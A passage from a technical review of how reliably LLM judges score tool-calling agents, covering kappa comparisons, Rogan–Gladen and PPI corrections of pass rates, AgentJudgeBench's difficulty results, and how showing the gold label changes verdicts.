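The second step uses kappa, which does penalise such a judge. Han and colleagues averaged the judge's kappa with each of the three people and compared it with the kappas between people:

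$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. A judge counts as "human-like" if its $z$ is between −1 and 1, as it was for 23 judges. Another four had a $z$ above 1, so they agreed with people more than people typically agreed with each other. Han and colleagues call these judges "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable or miss subtleties that people disagree about.

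Comparing judges with people in this way is sensible, but the cutoff of one standard deviation is unreliable. Three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. Poor annotation can also make judges look more human-like, because the more the people's kappas vary, the easier it is for a judge to fall within the cutoff. The results also depend heavily on the limit chosen. With a limit of 0.5, only 12 judges would be human-like, and with the conventional limit of 1.96, 33 would be. I trust the comparison of average kappas more than the categories.

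### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's errors also distort the pass rate that it reports for an agent. If a developer knows the judge's two error rates, simple algebra can correct for them. Let $\theta$ be the agent's true pass rate and $p$ the judge's. The judge passes a share $1 - \text{FNR}$ of the good outputs and a share FPR of the bad ones:

$$p = \theta(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\theta)\,\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + \theta(1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR})$$

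Solving for the true rate gives:

$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The denominator is Youden's J. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge is better than random guessing, so J must be above 0. That paper estimates how often a model fails, so its "positives" are failures. It is worth checking which verdict a paper calls positive before using its error rates.

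The two judges from Ma and colleagues gave very different pass rates on the same 100 trajectories, but the correction brings them together.

| Judge | Judge's pass rate | FPR | FNR | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 34% | 0.036 | 0.273 | 0.304 / 0.691 = 44% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 51% | 0.179 | 0.068 | 0.331 / 0.753 = 44% |

The human majority also passed 44%. The formula has to return the human rate here because the judge's error rates were calculated from the same 100 trajectories, so the match is not evidence that the method works. On new data, the correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

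Lee and colleagues use the formula to show that the two kinds of error cancel out when the true pass rate equals FPR / (FPR + FNR). The judge's uncorrected rate is too high below this point and too low above it. The point is about 12% for Claude and 72% for Qwen, so Claude's uncorrected rate would understate the success of most useful agents, while Qwen's would overstate it for all but the very good ones.

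Uncorrected pass rates also make agents look more alike. If the judge's error rates are the same for two agents, the measured difference between their pass rates is the true difference multiplied by J. With Claude as the judge, agents with true pass rates of 30% and 60% would have measured pass rates of 24% and 45%.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

If Claude then passes 50% of a large new batch of trajectories, the corrected pass rate is 67%. But Claude's FPR of 3.6% is based on only 2 errors in 56 bad trajectories, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 12%. The FNR is based on 12 errors in 44 good trajectories, and its interval is about 16% to 42%.

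The second interval does most of the damage. Moving the FPR from 1% to 12% lowers the corrected rate from 68% to 63%. Moving the FNR from 16% to 42% raises it from 58% to 85%. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})}{m_1}}{J^2}$$

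Here $n$ is the number of new items that only the judge has scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good items with human labels. For a very large new batch, the first term is close to zero, and the 95% interval for the corrected rate is about 54% to 80%. Lee and colleagues make small adjustments for limited sample sizes, which move the interval to about 56% to 83%. Only more human labels would narrow this interval, because judging more trajectories shrinks only the first term.

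In this case, the extra labels should mostly go to good trajectories, since the FNR is the weak point. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about 10 good and 10 bad items, estimating the error rates, and then dividing the remaining labels with this rule:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \frac{1-p}{p}\sqrt{\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}}}$$

For Claude and the new batch, the rule gives roughly two bad items for every five good ones. A developer doesn't know which items are good until someone labels them. Choosing good items by the judge's own verdicts would distort the error rates, because the sample would leave out many of the good items that the judge wrongly fails.

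Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labelled items are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. That is too few for most purposes, because the judge in the example passes 30% of outputs and has an FPR of 30%, so the corrected pass rate is zero and the interval can extend in only one direction. If the same judge, with its FNR of 10%, scored an agent with a true pass rate of 50%, the formula above would require about 640 labels, split equally between good and bad items.

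Human labels alone would do better, since a developer would need only about 384 of them to estimate a 50% pass rate to the same precision. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected judge is worth using. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs and the true pass rate is 50%, it must be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot replies is better. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

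The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge to estimate six models' win rates, and set aside a random 10% of the human votes to measure the judge's error rates. Over 100 random splits, the uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models, while the corrected ones were close to the truth on average. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

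### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is another way to combine many judge verdicts with a few human labels, and it often needs fewer labels. It takes the judge's pass rate on the large batch and subtracts the amount by which the judge's rate exceeded the human rate in the labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p_{\text{new}} - (\hat p_{\text{labelled}} - \hat\theta_{\text{labelled}})$$

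A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human pass rate in the labelled sample and moves it by a fraction $\lambda$ of the change in the judge's rate:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \hat\theta_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{new}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

PPI++ chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. This makes PPI++ safer with a weak judge than the Rogan–Gladen correction, which divides by a J close to 0 and can give estimates that are far off.

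Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples if the labelled items are a random subset of the batch. The table applies their formulas to the judges from Ma and colleagues. It shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge, assuming 100 labelled items, a very large batch and the judges' measured error rates.

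| Judge | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 111 | 190 | 211 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 127 | 197 | 227 |

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, judging the large batch adds the equivalent of only 11 or 27 labels to the existing 100. With PPI++, it adds the equivalent of more than 100. PPI++ does better because it also uses the human pass rate in the labelled sample, which the Rogan–Gladen correction does not use.

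That human pass rate is only useful if the labelled sample resembles the new batch. In the example above, Claude passed 34% of the labelled trajectories and 50% of the new ones. For the true pass rate in the new batch, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 67%, PPI gives 60% and PPI++ gives about 56%. The jump from 34% to 50% is too large to be chance, so the labelled trajectories are not a random sample of the new batch, and PPI and PPI++ are unreliable here. The Rogan–Gladen correction is right if Claude's error rates are the same on both sets.

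Lee and colleagues show this difference in a simulation. They kept the true pass rate of the new data at 50%, varied that of the labelled data from 25% to 75%, and held the judge's error rates constant. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased, while PPI was biased whenever the two pass rates differed.

But constant error rates are a strong assumption for tool calls. If the new requests are harder, the agent's pass rate will fall and the judge will probably make more mistakes too. It is therefore best to label a fresh random sample from each batch and use PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen correction is better when a developer has to reuse old labels, although it is still worth labelling at least a few new items to check whether the judge's error rates have changed.

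### Comparing two agents

Comparing agents is harder than estimating one pass rate, because the judge's error rates may differ between agents. For example, a judge that favours models from its own family will have a higher false positive rate (FPR) on their outputs. Fiedler shows that a correction can be badly wrong when a developer ignores these differences.

In Fiedler's test, judges graded answers that two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to exam-style questions. The correct answers were known, so the true difference in the models' accuracy was also known. The table shows the estimated difference with Mistral Large as the judge, given as Gemma minus Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

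| Method | Maths (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

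In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the uncorrected verdicts put Qwen clearly ahead. Correcting both models' pass rates with the same error rates made the mistake far worse. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the difference, and its interval did not contain the true value.

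In the maths results, the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead although the two models were practically tied. The J values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero, so a developer might have concluded that the judge treated the models alike. When two agents are close, even a small difference in error rates can make one falsely appear better.

Fiedler therefore recommends labelling outputs from each model separately, at least until there is good evidence that the judge's error rates are stable across models. A report should name the correction, if any, and give the number of labels, the error rates and J for each model, and the difference in J, with confidence intervals. It should also explain which sources of uncertainty the intervals cover. When two agents attempt the same tasks, the calculation should pair their results by task, because both tend to do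 worse on hard tasks.

If J is low or differs a lot between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than trying several corrections and reporting the most favourable one.

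## How accuracy without gold labels falls as tasks get harder

AgentJudgeBench, by Verma and colleagues, tests whether judges' error rates change as requests get harder, using three levels of difficulty. When its six judges did not see the gold label, their average alignment with the programmatic scorer fell from 90.5% on easy requests to 78.6% on hard ones. But the alignment of a judge that gave every plan full marks would have fallen further, from about 88.9% to 75.5%. Most of the fall therefore reflects the generators making more mistakes on harder requests, so it is weak evidence that the judges got worse.

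### How the benchmark works

Verma and colleagues built 3,808 synthetic records in 15 business domains, such as contract management and energy grid operations. For each record, their pipeline started from the name of the domain and generated a scenario, a set of tools and code linking those tools, then a user's request and the correct sequence of calls. Software that used no language model checked the records for consistency and sent back the ones that failed. The correct sequence uses only 2 to 5 of the available tools, so most of the tools are distractors.

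The records follow six patterns of dependency between calls.

| Pattern | How the calls depend on each other | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each call follows from the one before | 812 |
| Fan-out | One call leads to several independent ones | 399 |
| Fan-in | Several independent calls feed a final one | 1,049 |
| Diamond | The work splits into branches that later rejoin | 501 |
| Optional enrichment | An extra call may add useful information | 823 |
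| Loop-like | Some steps repeat | 224 |

Every request comes in an easy, a medium and a hard version, all with the same gold label. The task stays the same length, but the harder versions are vaguer about argument names, numbers or which tools the user needs. For the meeting with Dana Reyes, an easy version might be "Create a 30-minute meeting with Dana Reyes, starting at 15:00 on 14 May", and a hard one "Can you get Dana and me together for a bit on the 14th, mid-afternoon?"

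Five generators planned the calls: GPT-5.4 and the open-weight models SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters. Verma and colleagues dropped any output that software could not read as a list of calls, which left 53,608 of 57,120 possible plans. This removed 15.6% of SmolLM3-3B's plans but only 0.1% of GPT-5.4's. The six judges (GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4) scored each remaining plan twice, once with the gold label in the prompt and once without.

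### How the scorer marks a plan

The programmatic scorer compares the plan with the gold label and gives four values between 0 and 1. Let $E$ be the gold sequence of calls and $G$ the generator's, and let $T_E$ and $T_G$ be the sets of tools that appear in them. The value for tool selection subtracts both extra and missing tools:

$$p_{\text{tool}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|T_G \setminus T_E| + |T_E \setminus T_G|}{|T_E|}\right)$$

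The value for order is the share of positions in the gold sequence where the plan has the same tool:

$$p_{\text{order}} = \frac{\text{number of positions } i \text{ where } G_i \text{ and } E_i \text{ use the same tool}}{|E|}$$

For argument structure, each call in the plan gets 1 if its argument names are exactly those in the gold label, 0.5 if it has all of them plus some extra ones, and 0 if any are missing or the tool does not belong in the plan. The value $p_{\text{args}}$ is the average over the plan's calls:

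$$p_{\text{args}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s(g), \qquad s(g) \in \{0,\, 0.5,\, 1\}$$

Coverage is the share of the expected tools that the plan includes, whatever else it contains:

$$p_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|T_G \cap T_E|}{|T_E|}$$

Suppose the gold label for the meeting is to look up Dana, check both calendars and create the meeting. The table shows what four faulty plans would score.

| Plan | Tools | Arguments | Order | Coverage | Average |
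|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the booking | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Emails Dana instead of booking | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Adds a needless time-zone lookup at the end | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Adds the same lookup at the start | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

The last plan scores lower than the first, even though only the last would book the meeting. The lookup moves every later call back by one position, so the value for order drops to zero. A sensible judge would disagree with the scorer about these two plans, which would lower the judge's measured alignment. Such cases are probably a minority, since a human annotator agreed with most of the scorer's values in a small check.

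For the $184.73 purchase, Llama-3.3-70B checked the amount before the timing instead of the other way round, so only the last of its three calls matched the gold label by position. The plan's average score is:

$$\frac{1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + 1}{4} = 83.3\%$$

QwQ-32B gave this plan full marks, and its alignment was also 83.3%. When a judge gives full marks, its alignment always equals the plan's score.

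### The fall from easy to hard requests

Alignment fell from easy to medium tasks and again from medium to hard tasks for each of the 30 combinations of generator and judge, with and without the gold label. The table gives the averages over the 30 combinations.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Fall from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the gold label | 88.9% | 85.8% | 80.9% | 8.0 points |
| Without the gold label | 90.5% | 86.5% | 78.6% | 11.9 points |

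As requests get harder, judges' accuracy falls about 1.5 times as steeply without the gold label as with it. Verma and colleagues also report that without the label, all six judges converge to between 77% and 82% accuracy on hard requests, whatever their size. They call this a structural ceiling that more capable models cannot overcome.

The judges' alignment on hard requests depends on which model wrote the plans, so the figures do not fit a fixed ceiling. Averaged over the five generators, alignment ranged only from 77.9% with GPT-OSS-20B as judge to 79.7% with GPT-5.4. But it was 69.0–73.3% for plans by SmolLM3-3B and 83.3–84.6% for plans by Llama-3.3-70B.

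Without the gold label, the judges' average accuracies range from 89.6% to 91.0% on easy requests. This range is slightly narrower than on hard requests, so the gap between judges doesn't shrink as requests get harder. Verma and colleagues recommend Gemini 2.5 Pro for easy requests and GPT-5.4 for medium and hard ones, but their figures match averages over only the four open-weight generators. When all five generators are included, GPT-5.4 has the highest average at every level, by as little as 0.3 points. Differences this small don't justify choosing one judge over another.

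### A judge that always gives full marks

To interpret an alignment of 79%, a developer needs to know what a useless judge would get. Verma and colleagues put this at 50%, which is correct for a judge that tosses a coin between 0 and 1. But their prompt tells judges to start from 1.0 and lower the score only for a clear violation, so the more relevant comparison is a judge that never lowers it. If $p_m$ is the scorer's value for measure $m$, that judge's alignment on a plan is:

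$$1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}|p_m - 1| = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} p_m$$

The right-hand side is the plan's average score, so over many plans the alignment of a judge that always outputs 1.0 equals the generator's accuracy, which Verma and colleagues publish separately. The table compares this accuracy with the alignment of the best of the six judges in each case without the gold label, in percent.

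| Generator | Easy: always 1.0 | Easy: best judge | Medium: always 1.0 | Medium: best judge | Hard: always 1.0 | Hard: best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1 | 95.7 | 92.5 | 92.2 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.7 | 94.1 | 88.5 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.3 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 87.6 | 74.4 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0 | 87.3 | 79.4 | 85.4 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 83.5 | 87.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 65.5 | 73.3 |

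A developer would have done as well without a judge for plans by Llama-3.3-70B. On easy and medium requests, all six judges scored below a baseline that always gives 1.0, and on hard requests the best judge beat it by only 0.1 points. The high alignment of 95.7% mainly reflects how few mistakes Llama-3.3-70B makes on easy requests.

For the three less accurate generators, the best judge beats the baseline by 2.4 to 8.3 points, so the judges found some real faults. The margin is largest for hard requests planned by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's accuracy is surprisingly low for such a capable model, below Llama-3.1-8B's at every difficulty level and below SmolLM3-3B's on easy requests. Dropping unreadable outputs probably makes SmolLM3-3B look more accurate than it is. The scorer may also be deducting marks from GPT-5.4 for extra steps that were justified.

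Small differences in this table could come from averaging, because the generators' accuracy is averaged over the six dependency patterns and alignment is averaged over individual records. Verma and colleagues report that weighting the patterns by their number of records moves their averages by up to 1.5 points. A shift of that size could reverse most of the comparisons for the two strongest open-weight generators, but it is too small to explain the margins for the other three.

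The results for argument structure are similar. The scorer's average value is 90.5%, so a judge that always gave 1.0 would reach 90.5% alignment. Without the gold label, the six judges reached between 88.2% and 89.9%. These averages may not cover exactly the same plans, but there is no sign that the judges improved on a constant score of 1.0, even though their prompt described argument structure as the most important measure. They had little to find, because the prompt did not include an instruction to look for missing arguments.

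The baseline also explains most of the fall in alignment. The five generators' average accuracy drops from 88.9% on easy requests to 75.5% on hard ones, a fall of 13.5 points. If a judge nearly always gives full marks, its alignment falls with the generators' accuracy, and Verma and colleagues observed that judges without the gold label mostly gave 1.0. Judges with the label deducted marks more often and followed the baseline less closely, so their alignment fell more slowly.

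A fairer measure of difficulty is how much of the gap between the baseline and perfect alignment a judge closes:

$$\frac{\text{alignment} - \text{baseline}}{100\% - \text{baseline}}$$

Without the gold label, the average judge closes about 14% of the gap on easy requests, 12% on medium ones and 13% on hard ones. These shares do not clearly fall as requests get harder, but an averaging error of 1.5 points would change them a lot, so they do not prove that the judges did equally well at all three levels. The low share even on easy requests is more worrying.

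A judge that gives nearly everything full marks is most misleading to a company monitoring its own agent when the work gets harder. The true accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell by 11.6 points from easy to hard requests, and such a judge's scores would show almost none of that fall. Alignment also does not measure how often a judge passes bad plans or fails good ones. Verma and colleagues have published every verdict, so other researchers could calculate these error rates for each level of difficulty.

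### Starting from 0.5 instead of 1.0

Verma and colleagues tested how much the prompt contributes to the supposed ceiling by changing the default score from 1.0 to 0.5 and having the judges score the hard requests again without the gold label. The table shows the six judges' average alignment, with the largest gain first.

| Generator | Gain in points | Default of 1.0 | Default of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
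| SmolLM3-3B | 5.6 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5 | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4 | 84.3% | 84.7% |

Verma and colleagues conclude that difficulty is the main cause of the ceiling for capable generators, while the prompt contributes more for weak ones. The claim about weak generators is well supported. When the prompt's default changed, the average judge's margin over the always-1.0 baseline roughly doubled for SmolLM3-3B, from 5.1 to 10.7 points. Under the old default, the judges were evidently giving full marks to plans whose faults they could recognise.

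The first half is less certain. Llama-3.3-70B makes fewer mistakes, so a stricter judge has fewer to find. But GPT-5.4 is slightly less accurate than Llama-3.1-8B on hard requests, yet the new default gained only 0.5 points. Perhaps Llama-3.1-8B made recognisable errors, while GPT-5.4 departed from the gold label in ways that looked sensible. If so, the judges had no good reason to deduct marks from GPT-5.4, and the low alignment would be partly due to the scorer's strictness.

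The new default raised average alignment on hard requests across the five generators from 78.6% to 80.9%, which matches what the judges reached with the gold label under the old default. A developer who uses this prompt should try both defaults, particularly with a small generator. But the published comparison covers only hard requests. On easy ones, where most plans are right, a default of 0.5 might lead a judge to mark down good plans.

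Combining judges does not help much either. Averaging all six judges' scores gave 79.5% accuracy on hard requests without the gold label, about the same as the best single judge. Averaging removes errors that differ between judges, but these judges mostly made the same errors.

### How reliable the difficulty levels are

To check whether the rewritten requests were really harder, Verma and colleagues gave 198 records to three of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three agreed that the hard version was harder than the medium one in 93.9% of cases, but they agreed that the medium version was harder than the easy one in only 58.1%. Many of the medium requests may be simple paraphrases, so the step from medium to hard is better evidence of the effect of difficulty. Alignment fell by 7.9 points on that step without the gold label and by 4.9 points with it.

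Making a request vaguer can also change its correct answer. In 76.8% of cases, all three models agreed that the hard version still called for the gold sequence. Most of the disagreement came from GPT-5.4, which accepted 77.8% of the hard versions, compared with 97.5% for Gemini and 100% for Claude. If GPT-5.4 is right, some of the generators' "mistakes" on hard requests are reasonable answers to requests that no longer match their labels, and some of the judges' full marks are deserved.

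The generators in AgentJudgeBench couldn't ask a clarifying question about a vague request, as a deployed assistant could, because their prompt allowed only a list of calls. They also had to write the whole plan without seeing any results, so they couldn't correct a call after an error message. These restrictions make the plans easy to score, but they remove two of the main ways a good agent deals with difficulty. The records are also synthetic, so real requests may be vague in other ways, for example by referring to a colleague's habits or last week's conversation.

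### Tests that a constant answer cannot pass

Other tests give better evidence that difficulty affects the judges themselves, because a judge gains little or nothing on them by always giving the same answer.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) takes correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent, inserts one fault into each, and asks a judge about both the faulty run and the original. It measures the share of faulty runs the judge flags minus the share of originals it flags, which exposes judges that flag too many runs. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every correct one, so its high detection rate doesn't show that it can tell them apart. A similar test would suit AgentJudgeBench. It would change one call in a correct plan and check whether the judge's score goes down.

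Another solution is pairwise comparison, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used in *Aligning Agents via Planning*. They showed judges two trajectories for the same task and asked which was better. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first trajectory would score exactly 50%. "Hard" planning tasks had more turns or more complex constraints than easy ones.

On tasks with a single user request, all 12 general-purpose models that served as judges did worse on the hard pairs. Their average accuracy fell from 77.7% to 67.1%, and GPT-5's fell from 83.9% to 62.2%. On tasks with several turns, 10 of the 12 did worse, and the average fell from 67.5% to 58.1%. GPT-5 dropped from 64.0% to 45.8%, while Qwen-Plus stayed at about 68%.

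Here the fall in accuracy cannot come from a change in how often the correct answer is "pass". But the hard trajectories were longer, which may have caused some of the errors. On single-request tasks, they averaged about 4,300 tokens (pieces of text, typically shorter than a word), compared with about 1,200 for the easy ones. The hard multi-turn set also has only 73 pairs, too few to distinguish GPT-5's score from guessing. Language models chose the preferred trajectories, although two people who checked 80 planning pairs agreed well with each other (kappa 0.71).

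*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 20 models reproduce human labels. Experts marked 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent trajectories as correct, neutral or incorrect. Fan and colleagues closely examined the errors of two models, and both used "correct" too often.

On tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, a judge that always answered "correct" would be right about 77% of the time, based on the published shares of correct steps. Only 3 of the 20 models did better. So the problem with AgentJudgeBench's alignment figures also appears with human labels whenever most steps are correct.

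Comparing two sets of question-answering tasks from the same study shows the effect of difficulty more clearly. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several articles, while GAIA has harder research questions that usually take more steps. A judge that always answered "correct" would score about 53% on HotpotQA and 38% on GAIA.

| Judge | HotpotQA | Margin over baseline | GAIA | Margin over baseline |
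|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | +24 points | 73.8% | +36 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | +6 points | 35.8% | −2 points |

The small model lost its entire advantage on the harder questions, while Gemini 3 Flash kept most of its accuracy, so hard tasks probably don't limit all judges to the same maximum accuracy. The six judges in AgentJudgeBench probably scored so similarly because the prompt encouraged them to give full marks and the measure rewarded them for doing so.

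Gemini identified the first incorrect step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 70.0% of HotpotQA trajectories but only 53.2% of GAIA trajectories. A developer who uses a judge to debug long runs should expect worse results than the judge's accuracy on single steps suggests.

### Vague requests and argument values

AgentJudgeBench leaves out argument values, where vague requests probably cause the most trouble. If a user asks for a meeting "mid-afternoon", the tool and argument names are still clear, but 3 pm is an inference. A judge would have to decide whether that inference is reasonable, which the benchmark's prompt forbids.

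Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested seven judges on values of this kind. They set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values overall, then compared how often it accepted values that appear in the conversation and values that do not. One test used default values that were in the tool schema but not mentioned by the user, such as a standard meeting length of 30 minutes. The judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values from the conversation, although they had been given the schema. Accuracy did not justify this gap, since 77% of the defaults in the test were correct, compared with 75% of the values from the conversation.

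The gap was even larger, 56 to 81 points, for values that came from earlier tool results but had been cut from the judge's prompt. Ma, Wang and colleagues had shortened each result to 1,000 characters, as deployed systems often do to save space. In one case, a rental car's correct ID number came after the cutoff, and all four judges shown in the example rejected it. Giving three judges the full history removed much of this gap.

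Other values matched nothing in the conversation, the earlier results or the schema, and the full history did not help with these. In a set of financial queries, the judges accepted such values, when correct, 23 to 32 points less often than correct visible ones. Some of that caution was reasonable, because only 45% of these values were correct, compared with 97.5% of the visible ones.

These errors are the opposite of those in AgentJudgeBench, where judges checking the structure of a plan gave full marks too readily. Judges that check values tend to reject correct values that the user never stated. A vague request leaves more values unstated, so a company that adds value checks to its judge should expect more false alarms on its hardest requests. The size of the effect for the strongest models is unknown, because five of the seven judges tested were open-weight models with at most 27 billion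 parameters and the other two were specialised scoring models.

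## How scores change when the judge is shown the gold label

Judges tend to be stricter when they can see the gold label. Laskar and colleagues at Dialpad found that two judges passed 2 to 8 percentage points more of the same responses when the prompt left out the gold call. In AgentJudgeBench, by Verma and colleagues, some judges' scores moved closer to the programmatic scorer's when they saw the label, and others' moved further away. Stricter verdicts are not always better, because some reasonable responses don't match the gold label.

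### The same responses, judged twice

Laskar and colleagues took the 313 CONFETTI items that require a tool call and turned each user request into speech. They used three text-to-speech systems, each with a female and a male voice, so every request had six spoken versions. Three voice models responded to each version. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored every response 1 or 0, once with the gold call in the prompt and once without it.

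The table shows the average percentage of responses that passed. The last column is CONFETTI's programmatic score, which gives partial credit for text values.

| Voice model | GPT-5, with label | GPT-5, without | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with label | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without | Programmatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 70.8 | 76.3 | 68.4 | 76.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 78.8 | 81.1 | 82.0 | 89.2 | 70.4 |
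| Qwen3-Omni | 77.1 | 83.4 | 77.7 | 83.9 | 60.4 |

Scores were higher when the judge was not shown the gold label in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge, model and voice. With either judge, the rise was statistically significant for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and for GPT-Realtime-1.5 (p < 0.001 by McNemar's test). Laskar and colleagues give no test result for Qwen3-Omni, although its scores rose by more than 6 points under both judges.

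The smallest average rise, 2.3 points for GPT-5 on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, is about seven items per voice. Even if only those seven items had changed, all in the same direction, the exact test would give p = 0.016. Laskar and colleagues therefore probably pooled the six voices. Pooling overstates the certainty, because the six versions of a request are not independent items, but the direction of the effect is still hard to doubt.

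Judges outside tool calling also give high scores when they have no reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, and the ratings bunched near the top of the scale.

### Whether the ranking of models survives

The ranking of the three voice models was stable when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge but not when GPT-5 was, although Laskar and colleagues describe it as broadly stable across judges and conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for its own family may have helped keep Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live in first place. Without the label, GPT-5 put Qwen3-Omni first by 2.3 points, leading in five voices and tying in the sixth. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live is ten points ahead on the programmatic score, so a developer who relied on GPT-5's scores without the label would have chosen a model that was much worse at producing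 the expected calls.

The missing label explains only part of why the ten-point gap shrank. Even when GPT-5 could see the gold call, it put Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live only 1.7 points ahead.

The prompt is a more likely cause, because it covers the choice of tool but never mentions argument values. In 54% to 62% of the speech-induced failures that Laskar and colleagues analysed, depending on the model, the tool was right but an argument was wrong, missing or invalid. A judge that followed the prompt exactly would pass all of these calls, with or without the label. This would help explain why the judges' scores were 8 to 17 points above the programmatic scores even when the judges could see the gold call.

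The prompt's failure to cover wrong arguments does not fully explain why Qwen3-Omni came first. Qwen3-Omni also made more of the mistakes that the prompt does cover. About 151 of its speech-induced failures were a wrong tool or a wrong decision about whether to call one, compared with about 86 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live. But this analysis excludes items that a model also got wrong in text, and Qwen3-Omni had more of those. If those errors were mostly wrong arguments, the prompt would have hidden them.

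### Lenient judges and narrow labels

A verdict can change because the judge made a mistake or because the gold label is wrong. For the question about Jamaica's capital, the gold label was a knowledge-base lookup. Both of Laskar and colleagues' judges rejected the direct answer when they could see that label and accepted it when they could not.

Here the judges were more lenient than their prompt allowed. They were supposed to accept a response without a tool call only if none of the tools was relevant, and a tool that looks up facts is relevant to a factual question. The voice model had also been instructed to call a tool if one was appropriate. The mistake did no harm because the capital of Jamaica is common knowledge. If the user had asked how long they had to return a pair of shoes, a confident answer from memory could easily have been wrong, and a judge without the company's documents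 could not have known.

In the Portland hotel example, the gold label was a search with the city as its only argument. The model's question about dates counted as incorrect when the prompt included that label. Without the label, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the question and GPT-5 failed it, and the human annotators preferred Gemini's verdict.

This label is too narrow. The search evidently works without dates, so searching right away is a good response, but so is asking a question the user can answer in one short reply. Both responses should pass unless the company has a rule that its agent must search first.

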